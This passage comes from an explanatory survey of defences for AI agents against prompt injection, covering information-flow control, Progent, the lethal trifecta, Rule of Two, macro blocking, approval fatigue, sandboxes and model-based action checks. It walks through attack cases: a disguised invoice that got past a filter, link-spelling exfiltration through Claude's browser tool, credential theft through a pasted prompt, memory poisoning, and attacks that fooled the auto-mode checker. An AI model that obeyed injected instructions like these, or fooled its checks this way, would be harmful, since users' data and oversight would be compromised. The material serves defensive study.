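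In the broader *AutoDojo* tests, Ma and colleagues attacked ten defences with a program whose only feedback is whether its injections succeed. In each of six rounds, a language model guesses the kind of defence from the earlier attempts and writes a new injection. The attack success rate against CaMeL stayed at or below 1.8%, almost the same as with fixed attacks. The rate against Progent reached 7.7% with the most vulnerable of the five models. The rate against DRIFT, which combines a plan with a language model that looks for suspicious instructions, reached 9.0%, and adaptive attacks succeeded at least twice as often as fixed ones with every model.

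One example shows why filters do worse. A user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file that the attacker has edited. The standard attack adds a message addressed to the AI assistant, and the PIGuard filter removes it. The program's improved version looks like an ordinary invoice, with no message to the assistant. It includes an account verification fee of 0.01 and a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays the attacker. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard from zero to 28%.

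CaMeL doesn't have to recognise that invoice as malicious, because it records that the account number came from the file. But the account number on a genuine bill also comes from a file, so a policy that always refuses such numbers would stop Ana from paying her real bills too.

ROPE, another defence that traces where sensitive inputs came from, kept more of the agent's usefulness. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent solved 43.3% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. Only 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE. *AutoDojo* shares four of its six authors with ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

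These attacks took less effort and used less information than those of Nasr and colleagues, who could use details of each defence. They also ran for only six rounds. The results make it likely that CaMeL resists an attacker who merely rewords an injection, as expected from its design. They are weaker evidence of how it handles attackers who study a particular policy and look for harmful actions it allows.

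*INFUSE* (2026) tested two defences of this type, Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL, after adapting them to agents that work through a command line. Neither measurably improved security across five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. The simplified CaMeL derived a policy from the user's request and blocked commands that broke it, but left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations. The command line may be part of the difficulty, because it is much harder to write a policy for a single tool that can run almost any program than for separate tools that read notes and send email.

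### Use in commercial products

Some companies have put versions of the split into their products. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny employees' requests for access to company systems. Employees who want access have a reason to write requests that manipulate the agent. The company expanded Willison's two models into several agents with different levels of clearance, so that a manipulated agent can't reach the controls that grant access. This is the company's own account, not an independent test.

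Chrome's gating function applies the same separation to a single decision, but the browsing model still reads the pages and chooses each click as it goes.

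## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL's interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of each value and checks them before every tool call. This is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. Dorothy Denning set out its mathematics in 1976. An agent that uses information-flow control doesn't have to fix its whole plan in advance, but labels tend to spread until they block most of what the agent tries to do.

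### How labels combine

In the simplest version, every piece of data has two labels. One marks it as public or secret, and the other as trusted or untrusted. Anything made from several pieces takes the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of a secret file and a public web page is secret, and a summary of a trusted file and an untrusted email is untrusted.

Denning arranged labels in a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a join. The join, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For example:

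(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

Secret data must not reach a public place, and untrusted data must not influence a consequential action, such as sending an email or a payment.

Suppose Ana's agent asks to send an email to a supplier. Before writing it, the agent may have read her company's budget, which is trusted and secret, or a message from the supplier, which is untrusted but contains no secrets. The outcome depends on what it read:

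| What the agent has read | Labels on its email | Secrecy check | Trust check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget | Trusted, secret | Fails | Passes |
| The supplier's message | Untrusted, public | Passes | Fails |
| Both | Untrusted, secret | Fails | Fails |

The software blocks the email in all three cases without examining its wording, so the email wouldn't go out even if an injection in the supplier's message fooled the model. But the software would also block a harmless reply that Ana wanted to send, because the reply would have the same labels.

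### How FIDES labels an agent's data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these rules to agents. FIDES labels each message and tool result, and can label individual fields, such as an email's subject. It also keeps a label for the whole conversation, which becomes stricter whenever the model reads something with a stricter label.

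FIDES can label data with a list of permitted readers instead of "secret". If Ana, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Developers then give each tool a policy. FIDES has two basic ones:

- **Trusted action:** The tool runs only if the decision to use it, and any input that the developer considers sensitive, came from trusted data.
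- **Permitted flow:** The tool sends data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

The second policy does not stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits who can receive private data as a result.

FIDES hides some tool results from the planning model by storing them in variables, which keeps the conversation's label from becoming stricter. Willison's two-model design also hides data in variables, but FIDES hides only data whose label is stricter than the conversation's, so the planner can still read trusted results.

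Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Bob on Slack. The planner fetches the emails as variables, has a quarantined model summarise them, and sends Bob the variable containing the summary. Ana decided to send the message and chose its recipient, so the policy can allow it even though its text is untrusted and, as with CaMeL, may be false.

CaMeL's planner writes a program before it sees any data, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time and can open a variable if it needs to. Once it does, the conversation takes on that variable's label, and the planner may lose access to consequential tools for the rest of the task.

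### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. Hiding untrusted text therefore prevented most of the successful attacks, but the policy checks were needed to stop the rest.

The count of zero leaves out three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded as successful against FIDES with the checks on. The researchers inspected these and judged the actions harmless or permitted by the policy. They had also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company deploying an agent would not know in advance which fields an attacker would choose.

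The checks had a large effect on how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the other failures were intentional. Several banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

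FIDES tracks only data that moves explicitly from one place to another. As with CaMeL, someone who can see which tools the agent uses may learn something about the secret data it has read. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these leaks because doing so would prevent an agent that had read anything secret from taking almost any action visible to outsiders.

### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, the source code shows which inputs affect each result. If a program adds two numbers, the sum depends only on those two. A language model's output could depend on anything in the conversation, so it is safest to assume that it carries the labels of everything the model has read. If Ana's agent reads a newsletter in the morning, its request to pay her rent that afternoon counts as untrusted, even if the newsletter was about gardening.

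Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, call this problem label creep. Label creep explains why the policy checks cut the ordinary agent's success on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the flows inside a model as an open research challenge.

RTBAS, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to work out which parts of the conversation matter for the next step:

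1. A screener selects the relevant parts.
2. The software combines the labels of those parts.
3. It hides everything with a stricter label than the result.
4. The model chooses its next action from what remains. If the action breaks a policy, the software asks the user.

If the screener correctly excludes the newsletter as irrelevant to the rent, the model never receives it and the payment can proceed. If the screener leaves out something the model needs, the task may fail, but the hidden text can't directly influence the action. An attacker might still influence the action indirectly, because the screener reads untrusted text that could affect what it selects.

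Zhong and colleagues built two screeners for RTBAS. One is a second language model that judges relevance, and the other uses a small model's attention scores. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. One injection went unnoticed because it was in text supposedly written by the user, which the researchers had labelled as trusted.

Without attacks, the two screeners reduced the agent's usefulness by about 10% and 7%. The agent did much worse on Slack tasks, completing only 22% and 33%, because many of them require acting on what a website says. The tests refused every suspicious action instead of asking a user, so the agent would have completed more tasks with a user who approved the legitimate ones. On banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled both running time and cost compared with an undefended agent.

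### Rules on actions instead of data

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids label creep because its rules restrict tool calls instead of labeling data. In one of the paper's examples, one rule lets the agent read the 20 latest emails and another lets it send Slack messages only to Alice. Reading an untrusted email does not disable either action. But Progent also can't detect whether a message to Alice contains salary figures from a confidential file, because its rules don't track where the text came from.

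An injection in a tool result may cause the model that updates these rules to loosen them, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. Progent's revised version addresses this with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P′*) the set that the new rules would allow, the update takes effect automatically only if:

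*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update needs approval. The solver can establish that new rules permit something extra, but not whether the user would want it.

On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Both benchmarks use fixed attacks, and Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded somewhat more often.

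### Declassification and endorsement

Any practical system has to let some data cross the boundaries. Declassification lowers the secrecy of data, as when Ana decides a supplier may see one figure from the budget. Endorsement raises the trustworthiness of data, as when she reads an email and tells the agent to act on it.

Sometimes the developer authorises the exception in advance. Suppose Ana asks her agent to check her email for a meeting request and add the meeting to her calendar. FIDES hides the emails from the planner, so the planner can't determine whether to use the calendar. It can query the quarantined model, with the output restricted to yes or no, and read the result. If the result is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

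A yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted text is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy may accept a yes or no where it would reject a paragraph. An attacker can still turn a no into a yes, so accepting these answers is much more reasonable for a calendar entry than for a bank transfer. The AgentDojo tests did not include these restricted answers.

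Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might mark a document as trusted once a prompt injection detector has passed it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks on such detectors suggest it would.

In other systems, the user authorises the exception. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted, the user has to approve all ten actions individually. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

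Endorsing the email saves nine requests, but it also removes the protection against everything in the email. If the list has an eleventh item in white text on a white background, the user may endorse it without seeing it, and no later check will catch it. With separate approvals, the user would at least see the eleventh action.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data in the same way. Whether sharing a private fact is acceptable depends on who receives it and why, so their system prompts the user about each disclosure.

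Somebody also has to supply the labels and, as with CaMeL, write the policies. Some labels are easy to obtain. For example, FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. Policies are harder to obtain. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) discusses where they should come from and proposes extracting a profile of an agent's purpose from company policies, its assigned role and its configuration. But the paper's tools mainly use the profile to detect or filter suspicious behaviour, which is less exact than enforcing policies as FIDES does.

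### Planning to ask the user less often

The planner in FIDES isn't told which policies apply, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task without approval. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, built a version called Prudentia that gives the planner the conversation's current label and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the planner has to give a reason and list the tools it expects to use afterwards. If none of them is consequential, it can read the text without requesting an endorsement.

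They argue that earlier tests made information-flow control look worse than it is. Those tests compared agents that had to obey the policies without any help against undefended agents that could do anything. In practice, many products ask the user before each consequential action. The researchers therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking at all, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

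| Agent | Tasks completed without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a policy fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia made about half as many requests as FIDES in the tasks it completed (19.2 compared with 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

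Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of browser agents on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Injections diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. None diverted Prudentia, and it never had to ask the user anything. But the user's tasks were only to upvote a post or leave a comment, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written. Answering a question in a post would have been harder, because the agent would have had to read the post.

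The AgentDojo results are based on the assumption that users approve every legitimate request and refuse every malicious one. People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, which is a reason both to reduce the number of requests and to doubt this assumption.

### The lethal trifecta

Someone who connects an agent to a few tools at home is unlikely to label any data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler rule, which is never to give one agent all three of these:

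- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data

An agent that can read untrusted text, access private data and send data out can follow an attacker's instructions to leak that data. Willison's example of this forbidden combination is a set of tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The tools could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could use a bug report to tell the agent to copy private code into a public proposal.

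Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Injections can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. OpenAI intends the mode for people at higher risk, since it removes some features.

It is hard to find every way that data can leave a system. Anthropic's Claude has a tool for opening web pages, and the model couldn't use it to send out stolen data in an address it had made up. The tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's records of which pages Claude opened revealed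 the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to cover harmful actions as well as theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
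- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three, and can't start a new session with an empty conversation, must be supervised through human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta gives several hypothetical examples:

| Agent | Properties | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that reads all mail and sends replies by itself | A, B and C | Forbidden without supervision |
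| Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't make up web addresses |
| Research assistant that browses and fills in forms | A and C | The browser has none of the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information |
| Coding agent on a company's internal systems | B and C | The agent reads only material from trusted authors |

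The email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by sending only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. It might research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

Both rules in effect give the whole session a single label. This makes them much easier to apply than FIDES, but they can't distinguish actions influenced by an untrusted email from those that weren't.

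Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. The research assistant, for example, could post spam in the forms it fills in. Meta accepted the criticism and revised the diagram. Meta presents the rule as a minimum that prevents the most severe consequences, not as proof that an agent is secure.

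A limit on each session also fails if the agent remembers things between sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker, including those that involved no untrusted text.

### Agents that need all three

The most common complaint about these rules is that they exclude much of what people want agents to do. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how restrictive the trifecta is. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, look up customer records and send replies. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background agents, for which asking a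 person would be disruptive or ineffective.

Finer labels could allow part of this work. Suppose the software verifies which customer sent an email and labels that customer's record as readable by them. The permitted-flow policy would then let the agent use that record in its reply. An injection could make the reply wrong or rude, but the policy would block a reply that drew on anyone else's record. Someone would still have to approve a refund, because it would be a consequential action prompted by an untrusted email.

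## Blocking macros instead of asking, and approval prompts in agents

An approval prompt is a safeguard only if the person answering it reads the request. For years, Microsoft Office relied on users to refuse dangerous macros. Criminals learned to persuade users to allow them, and in 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet instead of asking. Coding agents also began by asking for approval before every command, and their makers are now replacing most of those prompts.

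### The "Enable Content" button

Companies use macros, small programs inside office documents, for routine work such as filling in monthly reports. A macro can also start other programs and open network connections, and its author can make it run as soon as someone opens the file.

Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) traces macro abuse back to Concept, a mostly harmless virus that spread through Word documents in 1995. Four years later, the Melissa virus emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list. Microsoft eventually stopped macros from running until the user agreed, which by the 2010s took one click on a button in Office's yellow warning bar.

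Criminals responded by putting instructions in the document itself. *That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* (Ducklin, 2022) describes how these typically explained which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it, and gave a believable reason. The file might be disguised as an invoice or a court summons. The real warning gave little information about what the macro would do, so people relied on the attacker's explanation. They had also seen the same warning bar on genuine files from colleagues, where clicking the button was the right thing to do.

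Check Point Research built software to find these lures by reading the text in their images, and used it to collect hundreds of thousands of malicious documents. Some criminals then distorted the images so that the software misread the text but people could still read it.

### How Office decides now

The 2022 change uses the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to saved email attachments and downloads to record that they came from the internet. If a marked file contains macros, Office now blocks them and shows a red banner with a "Learn More" button but no option to enable them.

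Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives the order in which most versions of Office check such a file:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or company has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the company has set a policy on macros from the internet, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's macros before the change, they still run.
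5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Administrators therefore have several ways to keep legitimate macros working. They can also turn the block off, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Resumes Rollout of Macro Blocking Feature* notes that their users then see the old warning and its button again.

Users can also get around the block by opening the file's properties and ticking a box that removes the mark. The change therefore only partly meets the last condition for a structural fix, that the deceived person has no override. An attacker can no longer point an arrow at a button, but can still try to talk the victim through several steps outside the document.

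The check also misses some files. Windows can keep the mark only on disks that use the NTFS file system, and files synced by the OneDrive app never receive it.

### Announcement, rollback and resumption

Microsoft announced the change on 7 February 2022 and began rolling it out to preview users in April. In early July, it withdrew the change, at first without a proper announcement, and then cited "user feedback". Ducklin, in *Office macro security*, points to companies that shared files through cloud services such as SharePoint and OneDrive. The companies thought of these services as internal storage, but Office treated the files as coming from the internet.

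On 20 July, Microsoft said it was resuming the rollout. It had rewritten its instructions to explain what to do about files on SharePoint and shared drives, but kept the block. The business versions of Office that were slowest to update received the block in January 2023. As with the SameSite cookie default, the trouble arose because legitimate users' work depended on the old behaviour.

### What attackers used instead

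Proofpoint reported in July 2022 that the use of macro-enabled attachments in malicious campaigns had fallen by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The use of container files, such as disc images and compressed archives, nearly tripled.

Proofpoint attributes the change largely to Microsoft, but the dates make that hard to prove. By June 2022, the new block had been rolling out for less than three months, starting with preview versions, so many targets could still click the old button. Attackers may have moved early because they had read the February announcement. Microsoft had also announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021, the month Proofpoint's comparison begins. A few large groups can also shift the totals by themselves. For example, most of the documents Check Point Research collected spread one malware family, Emotet.

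Later evidence fits Proofpoint's explanation better. Proofpoint's *Global Threat Landscape* reports that attackers' behaviour went through one of its largest changes from mid-2022 into 2023, when the block was reaching most users, and that criminals regularly changed how they delivered malware.

Container files were attractive to criminals because Windows marked the disc image that the victim downloaded but not the documents inside it, so Office treated those documents as local files. Microsoft fixed this for disc images in November 2022. Some criminals then hid malicious files inside OneNote notebooks, until Microsoft blocked the dangerous file types there as well.

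Check Point Research hoped that the extra expense and effort would make some less skilled criminals give up, which would reduce total harm even if skilled groups carried on. Counts of which techniques attackers use can't show whether this happened.

### ClickFix

ClickFix, an attack that spread from 2024, doesn't need a document. A web page shows a fake error message or CAPTCHA and tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying a command and running it. Because the victim runs the command using a genuine part of the operating system, there may be no marked file for Windows to check.

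The security company ESET reported that its detections of ClickFix rose more than 500% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, when they made up nearly 8% of the attacks it blocked. Microsoft reported in late 2025 that 47% of the attacks its Defender Experts team had notified customers about over the past year began with ClickFix. The percentages differ so much partly because ESET counted every attack its products blocked, while Microsoft counted only those its analysts had raised with customers. According to the website of the training organisation SANS, a prominent criminal group known as TA584 also adopted ClickFix in 2025.

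ClickFix appeared about two years after the macro block, so it is uncertain how much the block contributed to it. But both ClickFix and the old lures work because a person can start a program and an attacker can give them a reason to. Employers can block the command line for staff who never need it, but nobody can do that for people on their own computers.

Similar pages can trick agents that operate a computer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists "AI ClickFix" as one of eleven real attacks and attributes it partly to the agent having more permissions than its task required.

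An attacker can also trick the agent's user into giving it a malicious prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would have prevented this, but labels that separate the user's instructions from untrusted text would not have helped, because the user had pasted the prompt in.

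### Why people stop reading approval prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic expected developers to understand these requests, but it saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

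Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. Anthropic tested whether people noticed dangerous requests by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

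Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of warnings that found much the same. People accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate, and the effect of a warning depended strongly on its design. This helps explain why the banners in Lain and colleagues' phishing experiment worked so well, since they appeared only on suspicious emails.

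Attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period. Yu and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

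Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them all, and that 43% of users had told it to allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which permits almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

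### Letting users write rules in advance

If people tire of individual requests, they could decide once and let software apply the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually, a second relied on a model to review actions automatically, and a third wrote rules that set spending, sending, deleting and reading private information to "allow", "ask" or "never".

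The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed each action individually, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Individual approval also did about 6 points better than automatic review, though a gap that small could be due to chance. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did far worse than its automatic check. One possible reason for the difference is that Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire of them.

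### Limits enforced by a sandbox

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files, but it can change only those in the project's folder and use only the network addresses the user has allowed. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's secret keys. With unrestricted file access, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

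Inside the sandbox, the agent can mostly work without asking, and Anthropic found that this cut approval prompts by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

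A sandboxed agent can still damage whatever is inside the sandbox or misuse a permitted connection. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file in the agent's folder, along with an access key for the researcher's Anthropic account. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the researcher's account. The network check allowed the upload because it was going to a genuine Anthropic server. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the key issued for that session.

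A sandbox also has to be active before any untrusted code runs. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project.

When the sandbox stops an action, the software can either ask the user or refuse. Asking is convenient for developers, who can often judge a command. Cowork's users usually can't, so Anthropic put the work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user has shared. In Cowork's first version, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to a command. This design is closer to a security key than to the old macro warning, because it gives a tired user no way to approve a blocked action.

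### A second model that judges each action

Some useful actions, such as publishing code or installing a package, require access outside the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send approval requests for these actions to another model instead of a person.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check works:

1. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files and editing the project.
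2. A fast model check looks at everything else and either allows it or flags it. It is deliberately quick to flag.
3. The model reasons at more length about flagged actions and makes the final decision.
4. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not web pages, files or the agent's own explanations. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger and the agent tries to follow them, the checking model receives only a request to send passwords, which the user never asked for. Chrome's gating function similarly keeps untrusted text away from the decision, though with the checking model an attacker may still influence the wording of the command under review.

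In Anthropic's first tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

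In the later experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did, and its performance did not decline over a session. But those commands were obviously dangerous, so they were easier to judge than the 52 real cases.

The check's benefit against prompt injection is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the check had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The benefit was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review lowered the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and did not adapt to either check.

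Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, looked for weaknesses in the check. After Anthropic fixed the ones Apollo reported, the check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers also misled Auto-review into approving commands. They do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

Automatic review is now standard in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November every subscription plan started interactive sessions in auto mode.

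The replacements for approval prompts differ in whether anyone still has to judge the action:

| Replacement | What decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | A fixed rule | The rule blocks useful work or overlooks a route |
| Sandbox that asks at its boundary | A fixed rule, then a person | The person approves without reading |
| Sandbox that refuses at its boundary | A fixed rule | The agent misuses something inside or a permitted connection |
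| Second model | A model | The model misjudges the action or an attacker misleads it |

Refusals disrupt work less when they stop an agent than when they stop a person. Companies complained when Office blocked their macros, but Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time when a request was refused. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample, Auto-review refused seven of 720 requests, and only three of the seven refusals ended with a question to the user. But the alternative can be worse than the original, so a check has to cover the agent's next attempt as well as its first. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website, and auto mode stopped it.

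### Prompts worth keeping

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. People are most likely to read approval prompts when they are rare. The agent's sandbox can remove most routine requests, and labels like Prudentia's can remove others. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people do engage when they have a meaningful choice to make.

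For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools make it clearer whether the user can undo an action. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An agent could then edit a draft without asking, since the user can restore the old version, but would have to ask before sending it.

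An approval prompt also has to show what the user needs to judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection gets the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

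Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
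| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt would show that the attachment came from the raw invoices. Its advantage over the full log could be due to chance, but its improvement over the short description is large. It takes about twice as long to read, which is reasonable for a few decisions a day but not for hundreds. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than an ordinary user would, which probably kept them alert.

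Whatever the prompt shows must come from the action itself. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can leave out the harmful part, much as the macro lures supplied their own account of Microsoft's warning. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway outside the agent to prevent this:

1. The gateway stores the exact action that the agent has requested.
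2. It writes the approval card from that stored action, and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves with a passkey on their phone, which signs a digest of the action.
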